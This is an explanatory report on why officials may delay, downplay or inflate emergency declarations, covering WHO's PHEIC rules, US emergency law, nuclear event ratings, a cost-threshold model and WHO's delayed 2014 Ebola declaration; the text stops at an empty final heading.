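# Political incentives to delay, downplay or inflate emergency declarations

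## What an emergency declaration does, and how to tell a motive from honest doubt

An emergency declaration is a formal statement by an authorised person or body that an emergency exists. Unlike an ordinary warning, it activates powers, funding, duties or outside help that are legally reserved for emergencies. The head of the World Health Organization (WHO) makes such declarations about outbreaks, and presidents and governors make them about wars, floods and other emergencies. The people who decide often have their own interests at stake. A declaration can reduce a country's tourism and exports, drive away a company's customers or lead to a minister losing his job, so officials have reason to wait or to downplay the danger. It can also bring them budgets, attention or powers that they already wanted, which gives them reason to declare early or exaggerate. None of this requires corruption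 or lies. An official may sincerely believe that another week of data will settle the matter and also benefit from the delay, so outsiders have to work out which reason held the declaration back.

People who allege a cover-up often confuse three acts: declaring an emergency, rating an event's severity, and notifying others of an incident. Different people perform these acts under different rules. A severity rating places an event on a published scale, as magnitude does for an earthquake, and need not trigger any emergency powers or funding. In an incident notification, a company or state tells an authority, or someone affected, that something has happened.

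### Who notifies, who declares and who rates

For disease, the rules on notifying and declaring emergencies are in the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds 196 countries. WHO's member states last amended them in the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies* (2024). A government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing any event on its territory that "may constitute" an international health emergency. WHO generally keeps the report from other states until its Director-General declares an emergency, WHO confirms international spread, or one of a few other conditions is met. WHO can also pick up reports from other sources and ask the government to verify them within 24 hours. If the government turns down WHO's help and the risk is large enough, WHO should tell other states what it knows.

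The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). A PHEIC is an extraordinary event that poses a health risk to other states through the international spread of disease and potentially requires a coordinated international response. The Director-General first consults the state where the outbreak is happening and, if the two agree, seeks the views of an Emergency Committee of outside experts. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the question goes through the committee procedure anyway, so the state cannot block a declaration by objecting. The Director-General must weigh the committee's advice along with the state's information, a decision instrument annexed to the International Health Regulations, the scientific evidence and an assessment of the risks.

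A PHEIC has less legal force than its name suggests. The Director-General issues temporary recommendations on matters such as screening travellers. These are not binding and expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them. WHO may offer to mobilise international help, and the Director-General must work to remove barriers to vaccines, medicines and equipment.

The 2024 amendments added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". This is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions. The first three are that the disease has spread widely to and within several states, exceeds the capacity of their health systems, and causes substantial social or economic disruption. A high risk of any of these is enough to meet that condition, so the Director-General can declare a pandemic emergency before hospitals fill. The fourth is that the disease requires rapid,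 equitable international action involving whole governments and societies. WHO's overview *International Health Regulations* counts 182 of the 196 countries under the amended text, in force since 19 September 2025.

The United States uses the same word for a looser procedure, which involves no expert committee. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president declares a national emergency and must name the statutory powers that the declaration activates (Congressional Research Service, *National Emergency Powers*, 2019). The emergency ends after a year unless the president continues it, and Congress can end it sooner by joint resolution. Congress passed the Act after senators found that four old proclamations, the earliest from 1933, were still in effect, and that some 470 provisions of federal law gave the executive extraordinary powers in an emergency. The yearly limit has not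 kept emergencies short. In February 2019 the Congressional Research Service counted 31 still in effect out of 53 declared under the Act. The oldest, from November 1979, blocks Iranian government property, and many of the others impose sanctions on foreign persons. An American declaration is therefore much better evidence of which powers a president wants to use than of how grave the danger is.

A nuclear accident's severity rating can be quite separate from an emergency declaration. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) runs from 0 to 7, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, helped develop the scale and runs the network that circulates the ratings, but it does not assign them. Each participating country designates a national officer who posts its ratings, according to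 the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009). In Britain, the nuclear regulator appoints this officer, who settles any dispute over the final rating, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Role of the UK International Nuclear & Radiological Event Scale (INES)*. Japan's nuclear regulator likewise made the decision to raise the Fukushima accident to level 7 on 12 April 2011. The IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011) records that the agency confirmed receiving the rating and attributed the decision to the regulator.

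An INES level creates no powers or duties. The IAEA tells states not to base their emergency response on the scale, and not to let the size of the response influence the rating. Japan's government extended its evacuation planning beyond 20 kilometres on 11 April, the day before the new level 7 rating, because it forecast that residents there could receive more than 20 millisieverts of radiation within a year. The public does not separate rating from response so clearly. Jeff Merrifield, a former US nuclear commissioner who had since joined an industry contractor, wrote in *Was Fukushima Rated Correctly on INES?* (2011) that the level 7 announcement heightened fears that the accident was getting worse, when the rating more likely lagged behind events at the site.

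### Two errors, and what hindsight does to them

Officials deciding whether to declare an emergency can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a declaration or warning without matching harm afterwards. A missed emergency is a real emergency that nobody declares, or that someone declares too late to help. Critics have accused WHO of both. It declared the 2009 H1N1 influenza a PHEIC almost as soon as laboratories had confirmed the virus, and critics called this an over-reaction when the illness seemed mild. Five years later, critics said WHO was too slow over Ebola.

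A false alarm or a missed emergency does not prove that an official was at fault. An official who declares an emergency whenever the chance of disaster reaches one in five will raise about four false alarms for every real emergency, if most cases are near that threshold and the estimates are accurate, and this may still be an excellent policy. An official who waits when the chance is one in twenty will sometimes fail to declare before a real disaster.

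In hindsight, though, a missed emergency looks far worse than it did at the time. Suppose a health ministry receives twenty reports of unexplained illness in a year, each with a one in twenty chance of growing into an epidemic, and orders more tests every time before saying anything. On average, one of the twenty becomes an epidemic. Investigators then find that the ministry had that report for three weeks and ask why it waited. Nobody investigates the other nineteen, where waiting did no harm and spared the country a false alarm each time. The ministry may still have been wrong to wait, if an epidemic does more harm than nineteen false alarms, but investigators can't determine that from the one case.

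The word "late" also makes it harder to tell a motive from honest doubt, because people call a declaration late only once harm has shown that an earlier one would have helped. There is then always an earlier date on which somebody could have acted, and usually a memo or laboratory result from around that date. If the emergency had never come, the same memo would be an example of sensible caution.

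Merrifield's article shows that a rating can be open to dispute even when the whole timeline is known. Writing sixteen days after the level 7 rating, he argued that the rating should have been raised a week or two sooner, but also that level 7 might be too high, since the evidence suggested that Chernobyl had released about ten times as much radioactivity. Both views could be right if the correct rating was level 6, but he did not say so. If an experienced regulator could still be unsure in hindsight which rating was correct, it is hard to blame the officials on the spot merely for not having reached it.

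Sudeepa Abeysinghe, a social scientist at the University of Edinburgh, offers a better starting point in *Action and Inaction*, which compares WHO's responses to H1N1 and Ebola. Abeysinghe asks when WHO acts at all, rather than why it did not act sooner in one case. This shifts the focus from one bad outcome to the rule a decision-maker follows across many cases, and there is evidence of that rule from before anyone knew the outcomes.

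### The test of motive

Three questions help separate self-interest from honest uncertainty when a declaration seems late: whether the decider had the information at the time, whether the records show reasons for the delay unrelated to the hazard, and whether officials declared similar events sooner. When a declaration seems inflated, the questions are whether the decider had evidence that the danger was slight, whether the records show some other use for the powers, and whether officials left similar events undeclared. This test is this report's own, and no court or agency applies it. It helps organize the evidence but does not prove motive.

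A decision-maker who did not have the information did not conceal it, but the organisation may still be at fault. Someone lower down may have held back the report, and an official who expects bad news can avoid asking for it. The International Health Regulations leave room for delay because the 24-hour notification deadline starts when the state has assessed the information. A state that assesses slowly can notify weeks after the first cases and still meet the deadline. A useful chronology therefore gives separate dates for when officials received, assessed and passed on the information.

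A decision-maker who had the information could have acted, but whether doubt excuses the delay depends on which act was missing. Notification requires only an event that may turn out to be an emergency, so uncertainty is a poor reason for failing to notify. It is also a weak reason for publishing no rating, since the IAEA recommends a provisional one while the facts are incomplete. A low provisional rating can still be honest, because the IAEA expects the level to reflect what has occurred so far, even if a large release is possible. An official may therefore rate an accident low while fearing much worse. Doubt is the best excuse when the missing act is declaring a PHEIC, which requires a judgement that the event is extraordinary and threatens other countries.

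Records showing that officials considered reasons other than the hazard come closest to showing a motive. For example, minutes might show a minister asking to hold an announcement until after an election. That would prove the minister had the election in mind, but not that it changed the date, because the evidence on the hazard might have justified waiting anyway. An investigator has to examine that evidence separately.

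Officials are required to weigh some considerations that can look like improper motives. The Regulations direct the Director-General to assess the risk of interference with international traffic, and Abeysinghe lists the risk of travel or trade restrictions among the grounds for a PHEIC. Under that criterion, likely trade disruption counts in favour of declaring. A mention of trade in a committee's papers therefore proves nothing until one knows whether it was a reason to declare or to delay. If it was a reason to delay, the decider needs to explain it, but the motive was not necessarily improper. The Regulations also aim to avoid unnecessary interference with trade, and an official may honestly fear that a declaration will prompt pointless border closures.

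Records that reveal a selfish motive are stronger evidence than records that reveal none, because people seldom write such motives down and settle a good deal in conversation. American law helps a little, because the president has to name the powers that a declaration activates. Outsiders can compare those powers with the danger the president describes, and a poor fit is a sign that the president has inflated the emergency.

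Comparing similar events is most informative when the same decision-maker applied the same rule to evidence of the same quality, which seldom happens. In the influenza and Ebola outbreaks that Abeysinghe compares, WHO acted under the same treaty but moved much faster on influenza. The explanation offered is that WHO's criteria and habits favour diseases that are new and travel fast. States must automatically report every human case of a new influenza subtype. Ebola was deadly, but it had been known since 1976 and spread through close contact, so it did not look like the kind of threat the rules were written for. This could explain the difference in speed without anyone protecting an interest, but it rests on two cases and does not rule out that a motive also played a part. The people who wrote the rules also had interests of their own. Abeysinghe traces the diseases on the automatic list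 partly to WHO's past successes and partly to security worries at the time governments revised the treaty.

There are usually few comparable events. When Abeysinghe wrote, WHO had declared only three PHEICs under the 2005 Regulations. The IAEA advises against using INES ratings to compare countries' safety performance, partly because so few events are rated level 2 or above. Even if officials handled every similar event just as slowly, that would fit a consistent interest as well as it fits a consistent and honest standard.

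### Has any government declared an AI emergency?

One search of the news from October to early December 2026 found no government that had formally declared an emergency over an AI incident. The search could have missed a local declaration, but other writing from those months also suggests there had been none. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, reported that the senator's 2 December speech changed no law, since only the president can declare a national emergency. The Cato Institute's response to the speech, *No, Senator Sanders, There's Not an AI National Emergency*, still treated a declared AI emergency as a future possibility.

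*The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, an October 2026 paper from the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that many American states already define a disaster broadly enough to include any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. A governor who declared one over an AI system could, in many states, suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. Cato wants governors to act only on objective, verifiable findings, and argues that an AI company's internal warning should not be enough without independent scrutiny. That would guard against inflated declarations, but it would also make it harder to establish who had the information. The company that built the model may have most of the evidence, and a governor who waited too long could then truthfully say that nobody had shown it to him.

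## How private costs move the point at which an official declares

An official who has all the evidence still has to decide how probable an emergency must be before declaring one. This probability, the declaration threshold, depends on the costs of a false alarm and of a missed emergency. The official's own costs can differ so much from the public's that even an honest, well-informed official may declare far too late or far too early.

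### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that the emergency is real, f the cost to the official of a false alarm, and m the cost to the official of a missed emergency. These costs include anything the official wants to avoid, from losing a job to a bad conscience. The expected cost of declaring is (1 − p)f, since the alarm is false with probability 1 − p, and the expected cost of staying silent is pm. Declaring has the lower expected cost when (1 − p)f < pm, which rearranges to p > f/(f + m).

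A declaration can also have effects that do not depend on whether the emergency is real. It may bring a reward, b, such as a larger budget. It may also force the official to take back an earlier public reassurance, at a cost r. The expected cost of declaring then becomes (1 − p)f − b + r, so declaring pays when

p > (f − b + r) / (f + m)

In an outbreak, f is mostly the trade and travel that a country would lose, but it also grows if people take the next warning less seriously. Economists' models of outbreak reporting focus on the lost trade and travel. Any votes that a declaration wins are part of b.

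This example of how far the threshold can move uses illustrative numbers, not estimates for any real official. Suppose a missed emergency harms society nine times as much as a false alarm, so that f = 1 and m = 9. The best threshold for society is then 1/10, or 0.1. An official who would personally suffer 3 from a false alarm and 2 from a missed emergency has a threshold of 3/5, or 0.6. If the probability of an emergency is 0.3, the expected harm to society is 2.7 if he stays silent and 0.7 if he declares. The expected harm to him is 0.6 if he stays silent and 2.1 if he declares, so he stays silent.

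If he has already told the public not to worry, and taking it back would cost him 1, his threshold rises to 4/5, or 0.8. If he has given no reassurance and a declaration would bring him a reward worth 2.8, it falls to 0.2/5, or 0.04. He will then over-declare, and about 24 in 25 of the cases he declares right at his threshold will be false alarms, compared with the 9 in 10 that society would accept.

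To turn these thresholds into a delay in days, suppose the emergency is real and the evidence builds steadily, so that the odds (the probability that the emergency is real divided by the probability that it is not) double every three days. A probability of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9, and 0.6 means odds of 3 to 2, which are 13.5 times higher. That increase takes nearly four doublings, so the official declares about 11 days later than would be best for society.

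| Who bears the costs | f | m | b | r | Threshold | Date of declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | Best date for society |
| The official | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | About 11 days late |
| The official, after a public reassurance | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | About 15 days late |
| The official, with a reward for declaring | 3 | 2 | 2.8 | 0 | 0.04 | About 4 days early |

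Without a reward or an earlier reassurance, only the ratio of m to f matters, so high personal stakes alone do not distort the decision. An official who would lose ten times as much from either error would declare on the same day. To bring this official's threshold down to 0.1, his m would have to rise from 2 to 27. Conscience can lower the threshold partway. If he added society's costs to his own with equal weight, his threshold would be 4/15, or about 0.27, and he would declare only five days late.

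Under the formula, if taking back his reassurance would cost the official more than 2, the threshold passes 1 and he would never declare, even when certain. But this assumes that the reassurance costs him nothing if he stays silent, which is doubtful because reporters will find the old statement and quote it once people start dying. If it costs him an extra 1 in that case too, his threshold is 4/6, or about 0.67, and the reassurance delays him by little more than a day instead of four.

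An official may also overestimate the cost of admitting a mistake. In the survey experiments in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, Miller and Reeves (2022) found that elected executives who accepted blame in a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because people thought better of their leadership. Survey answers are weaker evidence than votes. Even if the official does overestimate the cost, he still acts on the cost he expects.

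### Why a missed emergency often costs an official little

In the example, the official's m is smaller than his f, although a missed emergency does society nine times as much harm as a false alarm. Research on blame avoidance, which means choosing the course that draws the least blame instead of the one with the best expected result, helps explain how that can happen.

Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. The political scientist Christopher Hood applied the idea to public bodies in *The Blame Game* (2010). In a review of the book, Andrew Massey quotes Hood's view that the motive to avoid blame is strong when officials have careers to protect and other people can benefit from blaming them.

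Sensitivity to losses alone cannot explain late declarations, because a missed emergency is also a loss, usually a much larger one. An official who expected blame in proportion to the harm would have a threshold of 0.1. The difference must come from how easily people can trace each error to him. A false alarm is usually easy to trace, since the hotels that lost their bookings know who issued the declaration, and they complain within days.

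Several people usually share the blame for a missed emergency. A laboratory may have sent its results late and an agency may have called them inconclusive, so each can blame the other. Politicians also spread blame on purpose. Weaver's later essay, *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (2013), describes them handing unpopular choices to commissions, which work best where the parties roughly agree and mainly need protection from angry voters. *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure* (James, Jilke and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment suggesting that delegation can reduce blame. People blamed politicians less for a failing service when a unit inside government ran it than when the politicians managed it themselves. Contracting the service out to a private firm did not reduce the blame.

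That experiment concerned a public service, but the same reasoning applies to emergencies when a minister signs the declaration and an agency watches for the danger. The agency takes some of the blame for a missed emergency, while the minister still takes the blame for a false alarm. If the agency also signed the declaration, delegation would reduce the minister's blame for both errors and might not change the balance between them.

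The blame also tends to come late. An inquiry may take years, and the official may have left office before it reports. If the blame would cost him 4 and there is an even chance that he will have left by then, he should count it as 2, which is the value of m in the example. He would have to count nearly all of the 3 from a false alarm, because he would bear that cost while still in office.

People may also blame the harm on nature, or accept that nobody could have stopped it. Even when voters punish a government for a flood or an epidemic, they would have imposed some of that punishment whether or not it declared. That part does not affect the decision, so m excludes it and covers only the extra blame for failing to declare.

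Fear of blame can work the other way. Massey notes Hood's point that it also discourages people from bending rules on safety and corruption. An official who misses a clear legal deadline for notifying an authority has broken a rule that applies specifically to him, so his m is larger than that of someone who judged a danger too small to declare. Blame explains only part of what public bodies do. In *Risk regulation under pressure*, Hood and Rothstein (2001) studied six British systems for regulating risk and found that only half came under substantial pressure to be more open. Those that did responded in mixed ways, which fitted a combination of blame prevention and organisations carrying on in their own way.

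### What voters reward

The costs in the formula are hard to observe, but election results give some idea of what a politician gains or loses by preventing a disaster. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares votes for the president's party with federal disaster spending in the three years before each election, using results from about 3,100 American counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It separates relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. The regressions control for fixed differences between counties, national swings, disaster damage and the party's previous share of the vote.

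Voters rewarded relief spending. When it rose from $1 to $10 a head in a county, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, which Healy and Malhotra calculate as roughly $27,000 of relief per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, yet they estimated that $1 of it prevented about $7 of damage within a single four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The $7 estimate is uncertain. Given its standard error, the true figure could be anywhere from under $2 to about $13, and an additional project would probably prevent less damage per dollar than the average one. Still, between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

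Short memories do not seem to explain why voters ignored preparedness spending. They ignored it even when a president started and finished the projects within one term, and counting only the last year's spending gave similar results. The form of spending mattered more. Direct payments to individuals won votes, but the study detected no gain from collective relief, such as help to local governments with clearing debris. Only about 0.4% of preparedness money goes to individuals, which is too little to tell from these data whether voters would reward it in that form.

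Like preparedness, a successful early declaration prevents harm, and voters cannot see how bad things would otherwise have been. A politician who declares early and is right should therefore expect little credit. One who waits may still win votes by spending generously on the victims, which reduces m further. If the official in the example expected votes won through relief spending to cancel half of his cost from a missed emergency, m would fall from 2 to 1 and his threshold would rise from 0.6 to 0.75.

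That conclusion about declarations is inferred from spending results, which have their own limits. Counties received about 1.8% more relief for each extra percentage point of the vote they had given the president's party. Healy and Malhotra control for the earlier vote, but an administration might also send money to places where its support was already growing, which would make relief appear to win votes. Their estimate for disaster damage bears more directly on m. Damage had a small negative effect on the vote that they could not distinguish from zero, although the effect roughly doubled when they counted only damage in the year before the election. Other studies they cite found that voters punish governments for droughts and floods.

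Hurricane Katrina in 2005 shows that m can also be very large. The federal government sent more than $94.8 billion in relief to the Gulf Coast, but the Republicans still lost heavily in the next two national elections. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters remembered the early coverage of the mishandled response. Katrina is only one case, and the Republicans had other troubles in those years.

Katrina also changed what voters would pay for, at least for a while. In 2006 Californians approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control with 64% of the vote, although experts had been warning about the levees before the hurricane. In New Orleans, 30% of residents named levees and flood defences among their top two rebuilding priorities in late 2006, but only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern in mid-2008. The questions were different, so the real drop was probably smaller. An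 official's m therefore probably peaks just after a disaster like the one he fears and shrinks as people forget.

Preparedness may win votes when people notice it. In the late 1990s, the Federal Emergency Management Agency's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because they could not rule out other differences between the counties.

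### When waiting is the right choice

The threshold formula treats the decision as a choice between declaring now and never declaring. Officials can also wait a few days for better information, and this can be best for everyone.

Suppose a laboratory test will settle the question in two days, and a two-day delay in a real emergency would cost society d. The expected cost of waiting is then pd, since waiting does harm only if the emergency is real. The expected cost of declaring at once is still (1 − p)f. Waiting is better when p is below f/(f + d), which is the original formula without b and r, and with the cost of a short delay in place of the cost of missing the emergency altogether. If d = 1, society's threshold for declaring before the result rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

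With a decisive test on its way, an official who held out until the probability passed 0.5 would be doing what the public needed, but would look almost as slow as the self-interested official, whose threshold was 0.6. Critics who apply the simple formula to such a case will wrongly infer a self-interested motive. They could also miss a real one, because self-interested officials value waiting too. If the delay cost the self-interested official one-ninth of his m, as it costs society one-ninth of its own, he would hold out for a probability of 0.93.

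Waiting is worthwhile only if the new information could change the decision and the delay does little harm. The harm is unlikely to be small in an outbreak that doubles every three days. If the official would declare whatever the test showed, waiting gains nothing, and if no test is under way, another week only lets the hazard grow. Records can help show whether an official is really waiting for evidence. If he is, he will usually have ordered the test, asked for it quickly and decided what result would make him declare. An official who is avoiding blame has no reason to hurry the laboratory.

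An official can keep the option of waiting by saying less at the start. One who says "we do not know yet" can easily declare an emergency later, while one who says "there is no danger" creates the cost r. Reassurance makes sense if it prevents a harmful panic, but an official who reassures the public mainly to get a quiet week makes the later decision harder.

### Committees and honest mistakes

The formula also describes one person's decision, but groups often decide whether to declare. Suppose five committee members see the same evidence and have thresholds of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. The committee would declare at 0.1 if any one member could do so, at 0.3 under a majority vote, and at 0.8 if everyone had to agree. Requiring consensus therefore lets one member with a strong private interest in waiting delay the declaration, and a larger committee is more likely to include such a member.

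A group can also declare sooner than an individual if its members know different things. Suppose a disease has a 1 in 100 chance of being dangerous, and each of the five has separate evidence that doubles the odds. Alone, each would put the probability at about 2%. If they share what they know, the odds double five times and the probability reaches about 24%, above society's threshold of 10%. Whether a committee is faster or slower than one official thus depends on how much information its members share as well as on how they vote. In the WHO procedure, the Emergency Committee only advises, so a reluctant member can block a declaration only if the Director-General defers to the committee.

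Officials can also be sincerely wrong about p. An official with no private interest and a threshold of 0.1 might start out believing that the chance of an emergency is about 1 in 1,300 when the best estimate was 1 in 100. Even if he then reads the new evidence correctly, his odds will always be about 13.5 times too low, and he will declare 11 days late, the same delay as the self-interested official's. His starting belief may not be foolish if he has watched hundreds of similar reports come to nothing.

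Private costs may also affect p itself. People tend to find reasons to believe what suits them, and an official who would suffer from a declaration may come to think the danger is slight. His notes would then show a sincere low estimate and no calculation about his career. The formula treats beliefs and costs as separate, so here it would give the wrong cause even if it predicted the date of the declaration correctly.

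### What would show the model to be wrong

If researchers know only the date of a declaration, they can fit the formula to any date, because some choice of f, m, b and r will always work. They can test the model only if they measure the costs, or a proxy for them, before they look at the timing. Possible proxies include the share of a country's income that comes from tourism and the number of weeks until an election.

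The most direct test of whether private costs move the threshold would use probabilities that officials wrote down at the time. If officials with much to lose from a false alarm declared at the same recorded probability as those with little to lose, private costs would not be moving the threshold. Such records are rare, and officials who expect them to be read may not record their true estimates.

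A cruder test compares the share of declarations that turn out to be false alarms. If the estimates are accurate, that share should be at most 40% for an official with a threshold of 0.6, but could reach 96% for one with a threshold of 0.04. It would count against the model if officials with the most to lose from false alarms had the same share as everyone else. The comparison works only if both groups face similar hazards, because an official whose evidence arrives in one sudden jump, as with an earthquake, will have few false alarms whatever his private costs.

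Changes in one official's private costs would give clearer evidence, and some evidence of this kind exists for decisions other than declarations. Weaver's 2013 essay describes how Sweden and Germany passed laws that cut pensions automatically when the pension system's finances worsened, and how politicians in both countries softened the cuts before elections. This fits the model, since an approaching election raises politicians' private cost of an unpopular step without changing the finances that trigger it. However, a pension cut is a certain loss to voters, while an emergency declaration responds to an uncertain danger.

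The effect of an earlier reassurance would be harder to test. Officials who reassured the public can be expected to declare later than officials who said nothing about the same hazard, but they may have reassured people because they thought the danger was small. That belief would delay the declaration even if taking back the reassurance did them no harm. A researcher would need to find cases where a predecessor or someone else had given the reassurance, and check whether a new official with the same evidence declared sooner than one who had given it personally.

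## Pandemic declarations delayed for fear of trade and travel losses

After WHO declares a PHEIC, some governments cancel flights to the affected country, refuse visas to its citizens or ban its goods. WHO usually advises against these restrictions, but its advice is not binding. The affected country loses trade and travel revenue, and outsiders can measure much of the loss. Officials who have seen this happen expect it to happen again, which gives them a reason to delay.

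A health ministry can be slow to notify WHO of an outbreak, and WHO's Director-General can be slow to declare an emergency. Only the ministry's country loses trade, but WHO relies on its member states for money and cooperation and could lose some of either by angering a government.

### How other countries react

Governments often impose trade or travel barriers after an emergency declaration. Worsnop (2017), in *Provoking Barriers*, counted 47 states that did so during the 2009 H1N1 influenza outbreak, against WHO's recommendation, most of them soon after the declaration. Most bans on pork imports targeted the United States, which had one of the highest case counts. These figures cannot show whether the declaration or the news of a new virus caused the barriers, because WHO declared the emergency so soon after the first reports.

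The West African Ebola outbreak of 2014 is a better test, because the declaration came on 8 August, four and a half months after the first report. Worsnop used newspapers and government documents to date every visa restriction, flight cancellation or similar measure by 194 states, 44 of which imposed barriers. Only Gambia, in April, and Bahrain, on 4 August, acted before the declaration. The other 42 did so from 9 August onward, and almost half of the 44 had barriers in place within about two weeks of the declaration. If "almost half" means 20, about 1.4 states a day imposed barriers in that fortnight, compared with fewer than 0.1 a day over the rest of the ten months studied.

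Governments might have been reacting to other events that week. The United States had brought home two infected health workers on 2 August, and Spain had a confirmed case on 7 August. Worsnop's regressions control for cases, deaths and the volume of news coverage, and they still show a significant rise in new barriers in the two weeks after the declaration. Of the other 43 weeks, only one had a significant rise, in mid-October, just after a nurse in Texas caught the disease from a patient. The number of cases had no detectable link with the number of new barriers, and about 90 days after the declaration states stopped adding them although the epidemic was still growing. Worsnop also checked whether worried rich countries had both pushed WHO to declare and closed their own borders. Richer countries were no more likely to impose barriers in those two weeks, but African countries were.

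This evidence comes from only one declaration. Worsnop's list of other events that could explain the restrictions leaves out the traveller who carried Ebola by air from Liberia to Nigeria in late July. WHO later gave that case as its reason for declaring, and governments may have been reacting to it too. Governments also restricted trade long before WHO could declare a PHEIC. In 1965, 33 countries imposed excessive measures over cholera in Iran, Iraq, Afghanistan and Uzbekistan. Publicity alone can provoke such reactions, and a declaration probably makes them happen sooner and closer together.

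Governments impose trade and travel barriers partly so that they can say they tried to stop the disease if it arrives anyway. Worsnop's earlier research on H1N1 found that governments expecting a backlash for doing nothing were more likely to act. Governments also face few consequences for imposing barriers. WHO may publicly name states that ignore its advice, but it named none in either outbreak, although more than 40 ignored it each time. All states would gain from early reporting of outbreaks, but none can credibly promise beforehand to keep its border open.

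If a declaration brings trade and travel barriers whenever it comes, waiting only postpones the losses unless the outbreak dies out before anyone has to declare. That used to be likely with Ebola, since the two dozen or so outbreaks before 2014 had infected only about 2,200 people in total. If the outbreak keeps spreading, the country suffers both the barriers and a larger epidemic.

### When a government reports its own outbreak

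In *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (2011), the economists Anup Malani and Ramanan Laxminarayan model a government that has private but imperfect evidence of an outbreak and must decide whether to report it. Reporting may bring medical help, but other countries are likely to impose trade sanctions. The government may escape those sanctions by staying silent, at the risk of a wider epidemic.

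They find that some sanctions encourage reporting, and a simplified version shows why. Let h be what a government gains from reporting, through help and a smaller epidemic. Let s be the trade it loses if it reports, and u the trade it loses if it stays silent and its partners suspect a hidden outbreak. The government reports when h > s − u. With illustrative values of h = 6, s = 10 and u = 0, it stays silent. If suspicion already costs it 5 in trade (u = 5), reporting costs only 5 more, so it reports.

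Malani and Laxminarayan also found that better detection may not lead to more reporting, because a more convincing report brings harsher sanctions. Suppose trading partners only half believe a poor test, and their restrictions cause a loss of 5. With h = 6 and u = 0 again, the government reports the outbreak. If a reliable test would raise the loss to nearly 10, the government stays silent, unless the better test also raises the value of help enough to offset the loss.

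Information from outside the government's control is less likely to discourage it from reporting. If journalists or doctors will reveal the outbreak anyway, staying silent saves little trade. WHO's power to use unofficial sources therefore lowers the reward for hiding an outbreak. But the model treats the government as a single decision-maker weighing these costs. It is less informative about a local official who hides cases from his own ministry, or about WHO, which has the report and must decide whether to declare an emergency.

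### Ebola in West Africa, 2014

WHO's reasons for waiting to declare an Ebola emergency in 2014 are unusually well documented, because the Associated Press obtained internal emails and memos. *Emails: UN health agency resisted declaring Ebola emergency* (Cheng and Satter, 2015) describes warnings from the start of the outbreak. WHO announced the outbreak in Guinea on 23 March. Two days later, a memo to its Africa director recorded that health workers were dying and that Liberia and Sierra Leone had reports of infections. In mid-April, a WHO Ebola expert, Jean-Bosco Ndihokubwayo, wrote to headquarters, "What we see is the tip of an iceberg", and asked for experienced staff.

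WHO was calmer in public. Its spokesman, Gregory Hartl, told reporters in early April that this outbreak was no different from earlier ones. On Twitter he asked whether people wanted to disrupt a region's economy over 130 cases. Reassurances like these made it harder for WHO to declare an emergency later.

The official figures were also too low because Guinea's health ministry shared only confirmed cases and deaths, leaving out suspected and probable ones. Pierre Formenty, WHO's Ebola specialist, wrote in a trip report that officials did this to play down the outbreak and reassure foreigners working in the mines. Guinea earns most of its foreign currency from bauxite, the ore of aluminium. A government spokesman said Guinea had never tried to hide the outbreak's extent. Counting only confirmed cases can be defended scientifically, but the ministry kept doing so while WHO pressed it to be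 more open, and it complained when WHO published different figures.

By early June this was the largest Ebola outbreak on record. On 4 June Lucien Manga, a WHO scientist, emailed Sylvie Briand, the head of WHO's pandemic and epidemic diseases department, to say that senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring an emergency. Briand replied that a declaration would not help to control the epidemic at that stage, and that the recommendations WHO would have to issue with it might hurt the affected countries without improving public health. She called using the International Health Regulations a "last resort" and preferred other diplomatic means for the time being.

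On 10 June Briand, her superior Keiji Fukuda and others warned the Director-General, Margaret Chan, in a memo that cases might soon appear in Mali, Ivory Coast and Guinea-Bissau. They also wrote that declaring an emergency, or even convening a committee to discuss one, "could be seen as a hostile act". The Associated Press found worries about the pilgrimage to Mecca that October. If Saudi Arabia tightened its travel restrictions, Guinea's government could face anger at home, since most Guineans are Muslim.

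Chan declared the emergency on 8 August, 65 days after Manga's email. By then nearly 1,000 people had died.

WHO denied that politics had caused the delay. Its spokeswoman, Margaret Harris, told reporters that "political considerations did not play a role" and that people had misread the documents, according to CTV News. WHO argued that people crossed the borders between Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone so freely that an outbreak in all three was not yet a reason to declare an emergency. It said it needed to see a risk to countries without that constant movement, which appeared only when the sick traveller reached Nigeria in July. Christopher Stokes, general director of the medical charity Doctors Without Borders, called this "a very strange argument" when the epidemic had taken hold in three countries. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention activated its emergency operations centre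 on 9 July, a month before WHO declared.

WHO's explanation appears in talking points written in 2015, but at least part of it dates from the outbreak itself. Fukuda told Chan in June 2014 that WHO should treat the outbreak as a sub-regional problem. The countries named in the 10 June memo all border Guinea, so the warning about them is consistent with his view. Still, the definition of a PHEIC makes no exception for neighbouring states.

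### Applying the test of motive to 2014

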